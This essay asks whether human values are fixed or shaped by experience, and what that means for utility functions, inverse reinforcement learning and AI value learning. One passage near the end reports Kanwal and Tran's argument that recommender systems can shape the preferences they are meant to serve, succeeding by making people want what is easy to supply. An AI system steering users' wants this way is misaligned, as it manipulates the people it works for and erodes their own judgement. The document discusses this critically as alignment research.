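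Suppose a woman takes the bus to work on 80% of days and the train on 20%, and a function assigns the bus a value of $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and the train a value of $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$. In a common model of choice, the probability of an action is proportional to $e$ raised to its value, so this function reproduces the 80% and 20% exactly. But it doesn't include her reasons for taking the bus, so if roadworks double the bus's journey time, it still predicts that she will take the bus on 80% of days.

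Utility functions in general leave out why someone wants a thing, as de Font-Reaulx points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. He proposes splitting the value of an outcome into two parts:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much she values the outcome for its own sake, and the impact is the difference the outcome makes to the other outcomes $x_i$ she cares about. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, getting vaccinated is worth $(-10 \times 0.05) - (-10 \times 0.20) = 1.5$. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, that value falls to 0, a change that can't be predicted from the number 1.5 alone.

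If the ground level were fixed, $r$ would stay the same for life, and a person's other wants would change only with their beliefs and circumstances. Context could still matter, but only in limited ways. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, the value of food depends on the state of the body, but always by the same rule, which has a few constants. Researchers who have estimated those constants from some meals can use them to predict other meals.

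If experience shapes values throughout, it can change $r$ too. A complete function would then need the person's history as an input and a theory of how people learn from it. Without these, it describes one person at one time, but such a description is often enough. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from cars, then predicted the effects of taxes untried in Denmark. They concluded that lower taxes on new cars and higher ones on petrol would make most people better off, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions. These predictions require people's tastes in cars to stay the same when taxes change, but not for their whole lives.

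Even a person with fixed values might not have a single utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that competing utilities often influence the same person's choices. Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad while her father is ill. Going scores 8 for independence and 2 for family, while staying scores 3 and 9. If she weights independence by $w$ and family by $1-w$, then adds the results, she will go when $w$ is above about 0.58. If $w$ changes with her mood, she has no single utility function, even though she cares about the same two things throughout. By contrast, someone whose values all came from experience could be perfectly consistent, at least for a while.

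### Reading goals from behaviour

Some AI researchers want machines to infer people's goals from their actions, as people constantly do with one another. They use inverse reinforcement learning to look for goals that would explain a person's actions, usually assuming the person pursues those goals fairly well. But people make systematic mistakes, so a researcher has to infer both the person's goals and their planner, which is the process that turns those goals into actions, including any biases.

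Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. A reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes standing in the kitchen with a knife, able to make a sandwich or stab himself. He makes the sandwich, which fits both of these accounts:

| Goal | Planner | Action |
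|---|---|---|
| Eat, and avoid injury | Always picks the best action for the goal | Makes a sandwich |
| Go hungry, and get injured | Always picks the worst action for the goal | Makes a sandwich |

In symbols, let $p(R)$ be the behaviour that planner $p$ produces from goals $R$. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Reversing both the planner and the goals then changes nothing:

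$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Watching the man for longer wouldn't help, because the two accounts agree about everything he would ever do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof for such cases. If two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any method that uses only the record must treat them alike. A method that is right about one of them 70% of the time can therefore be right about the other at most 30%.

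The two accounts are about equally simple if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing everything takes only two minus signs. An account in which the man's only goal is to do exactly what he does is among the simplest. The account most people would find reasonable is probably much longer, because it has to describe his biases. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

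Armstrong also gives an example that bears on whether values are fixed. An agent keeps pressing button A until someone else presses button X, after which it presses B. Another press of X switches it back to A. Perhaps the agent always wants to press A, and pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wants to press B, and pressing X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys pressing, and it always does what it wants at the time. Someone who knew everything about the agent's behaviour still couldn't tell whether it had a fixed value or one that changed with the context.

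A known fixed layer would break some of these ties. If everyone wants to avoid injury, the man in the kitchen isn't trying to stab himself. He is also evidently good at avoiding injury, which is some reason to think he is competent at pursuing his other goals. However, this inference assumes he plans equally well in different areas of life, and people who never burn themselves on the stove can still be bad at saving for retirement.

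Knowing what someone wants can also reveal what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. Where the player aims then shows how likely they think each kind of serve is to succeed. But Rawat and Rust warn that if researchers' assumptions are wrong, their model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about everything else. For example, a researcher who assumed that everybody hates the burn of chilli would have to conclude that people who eat it regularly either have some powerful hidden reason to endure it or make the same mistake at every meal.

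The wish not to suffer is therefore a less useful starting point than it seems, because people differ in what makes them suffer and because it leaves many ordinary questions open. A smoker who says he wants to quit may mean it and be failing, or he may want to smoke and be saying what sounds good. Smoking and quitting both involve some suffering, so his wish to avoid suffering doesn't tell us which he wants. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the assumed link between goals and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred goals, so a small mistake about the smoker's willpower could make us badly wrong about what he wants.

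The reader with the knife thinks a few obvious assumptions would rule out most of the dangerous interpretations. Armstrong agrees that any one of them is easy to reject, but thinks so many would remain that researchers would end up specifying the right answer by hand. The reader's view seems right in the sandwich example, but Armstrong's seems right in the case of the smoker.

Without a fixed layer of values, researchers would find it harder to infer people's goals, and one standard method would become unreliable. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that researchers can essentially identify someone's goals by observing that person in two sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the goals are the same in both. A teenager who moves from a village to a city might go out more because there is more to do, or because her new friends have changed what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences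 of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want, and find that their goals can be reliably inferred in some settings but not in others. Even this study assumes that the goals stay the same while the person gets better at pursuing them.

Researchers can also ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization* accepts that reliable statements can break ties that observation can't, but deciding which statements are reliable also requires assumptions.

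### Whether a person can be wrong about what they want

Someone who leaves law for music at forty may say they wanted music all along. If people's most basic values are fixed, this could be true, and they could have been wrong about themselves for twenty years. If experience shapes even those values, it is more likely that their values changed.

In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way, since otherwise an existing value has merely unfolded. For example, a child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. By this standard, the new desires of puberty might not count as genuine change, because they arrive on a largely inherited timetable.

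Someone who thinks ground-level values are fixed can reply that both of these adults want less violence and disagree only about how to get it. To find a difference in those values, we would need them to agree about what strong states do and still want different things.

Ammann mainly argues that people keep meeting situations they had never imagined. Artificial wombs, for example, could affect people's values about parenthood in ways nobody can predict. She thinks people can't already hold a hidden view about something they have no concept of, so forming a view must change their values.

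An example from De Font-Reaulx suggests a reply. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin may never have thought about it, but a scorpion threatens things almost everyone cares about, such as health. A fixed value can apply to a new thing without containing any concept of it, much as AlphaZero's rule for winning applies to positions no one has reached. This seems right, so novelty alone doesn't show that ground-level values change. It is less clear that caring about health and comfort would determine what someone thinks of artificial wombs.

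Ammann objects that one can always explain a change in values by inventing a deeper value that stayed the same. If someone comes to love poetry, for example, one can say that they only ever wanted pleasure. This objection, like the similar one to theories with one fixed aim, is weaker when the proposed value is specific, such as the need for sodium.

She also draws on two philosophers who describe how values change. L. A. Paul (2014) writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which profoundly change people, including their values, in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. The fixed-values reply is that new parents gain knowledge rather than a new value, because they always wanted closeness but didn't know how much of it a baby would bring.

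One way to compare these views is to imagine that a woman who doesn't want children learns exactly how motherhood would feel. If all she lacked was knowledge, she should now want a child. If she still didn't want one, but would come to love being a mother once she had one, the experience itself would have changed her values. In practice, a preview vivid enough to teach her what motherhood feels like might also change her values.

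Agnes Callard describes aspiration as deliberately trying to acquire a value that one can only partly appreciate. Someone might keep going to fine restaurants, for example, hoping to learn to enjoy haute cuisine. Callard says that such people act on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". A defender of fixed values could reply that they already want pleasure or respect and expect good food to provide it, or, in Stigler and Becker's terms, that they are investing in a skill. But then they should be equally happy with an easier hobby that was just as rewarding, whereas a true aspirant who switched would feel that they had given up. That suggests they want something more specific than pleasure, though it might only be the good opinion of people who know about food.

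People can also stop wanting things they can't have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls the resulting preferences adaptive. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate decision to be content with less. Someone who believes basic values are fixed can say that the fox still likes sweet grapes and has only changed his mind about whether these are sweet. If so, he should want them again soon after they come within reach, whereas a lost desire for sweet grapes might not return.

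Whether basic values are fixed matters when people's options have been unfair. A woman who grew up where girls couldn't study might say she has no interest in university. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that we shouldn't take such preferences at face value. If her basic values are fixed, she may be wrong about what she wants, and a real offer of a place might reveal that. If her upbringing shaped even her basic values, she may be right about what she wants now, and the objection would be to how she came to want it.

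People can make mistakes about their wants even if there is no fixed ground level. De Font-Reaulx mentions someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. By their own standards, this person is wrong to want to smoke, wherever those standards came from.

### What a system that learns values should aim at

Developers need some idea of what values are to build an AI system that learns them. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise finds that preferences dominate both theory and practice in the field. Relying on preferences is a problem if they change with the options people have, who they are with and how they are asked.

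Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes a more stable target by defining human values as the evolved adaptations that influence which outcomes people prefer, from a liking for flowers and mild weather to a sense of fairness. He offers this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible stories, but thinks it at least gives researchers something definite to study.

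Dearnaley's proposal comes closest of these to giving human values a fixed foundation. Evolved intuitions clearly rule out an AI that kills everyone, but they give only vague guidance on how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion, so many different utility functions are compatible with them. In the comments, Dearnaley allows that some adaptations may be conditional. If people who grow up in danger consistently give more weight to cohesion, that tendency might itself be one of the values an AI should learn. A critic replies that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe. This is a serious difficulty, because an AI that served everyone equally would have to overrule some of the values it had learned.

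De Font-Reaulx is more concerned with how a system could work out the rest of a person's values from a few known ones. People can't demonstrate their attitude to a catastrophe that has never happened, but a system could infer it from what they already care about. These inferences need a starting point, and he quotes David Hume on what it might be. In Hume's example, a man exercises for his health, and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because it is "an ultimate end". If Hume is right, the same starting point would work for everyone, although de Font-Reaulx doubts that pleasure and pain are the only ultimate ends. If experience shapes even people's ultimate ends, the method could still work, but the system would have to find a different starting point for each person.

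Pope and Turner are more interested in how people come to have values. Reward circuits that contain no concept of a friend somehow help produce people who care about their friends. If researchers understood how this happens, they might be able to train AI systems to care about people in a similar way. This approach doesn't need a final list of human values, which suits a theory in which there may not be one.

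Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems already help form the preferences they are supposed to learn. For instance, they say YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. If a system can succeed by satisfying people's preferences, it can also succeed by getting them to want whatever is easy to supply. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to control how systems influence people, so that preferences change only in ways people would endorse on reflection, and not through manipulation.

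A fixed layer of values would make it easier to tell when an app had changed its users' values for the worse. If everyone needs company, for example, an app that left its users isolated but satisfied would be failing them. Without such a layer, someone has to choose whether to rely on a user's judgement from before the change or after it, since the user might be horrified by the prospect but delighted with the result. Kanwal and Tran take a less extreme view, regarding abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent.

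### Fixed values and good values

Dearnaley points out that people evolved to love sugar and fat, and that many now become ill as a result. He thinks that in such cases an AI should consider what people would want if they knew more, rather than simply give them what they evolved to want. This brings back part of the proposal he hoped to replace. People may be better off resisting a value even if everyone shares it and it is very hard to change.

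The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what humans value, and that it is scientifically implausible that this happened because selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about what is good. If she is right, universal agreement that something is good may show only that wanting it helped people's ancestors to reproduce. She applies this even to pain, arguing against the view that it is bad regardless of anyone's attitude to it. Many philosophers would disagree, but they need some argument besides the fact that everyone dislikes pain.

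A value also doesn't have to be innate to be deep. A man who adopts a daughter might give up his life for her, but he didn't inherit that love. It grew from years of meals, school runs and bad dreams, and if the agency had placed a different child with him, he would love that child instead.
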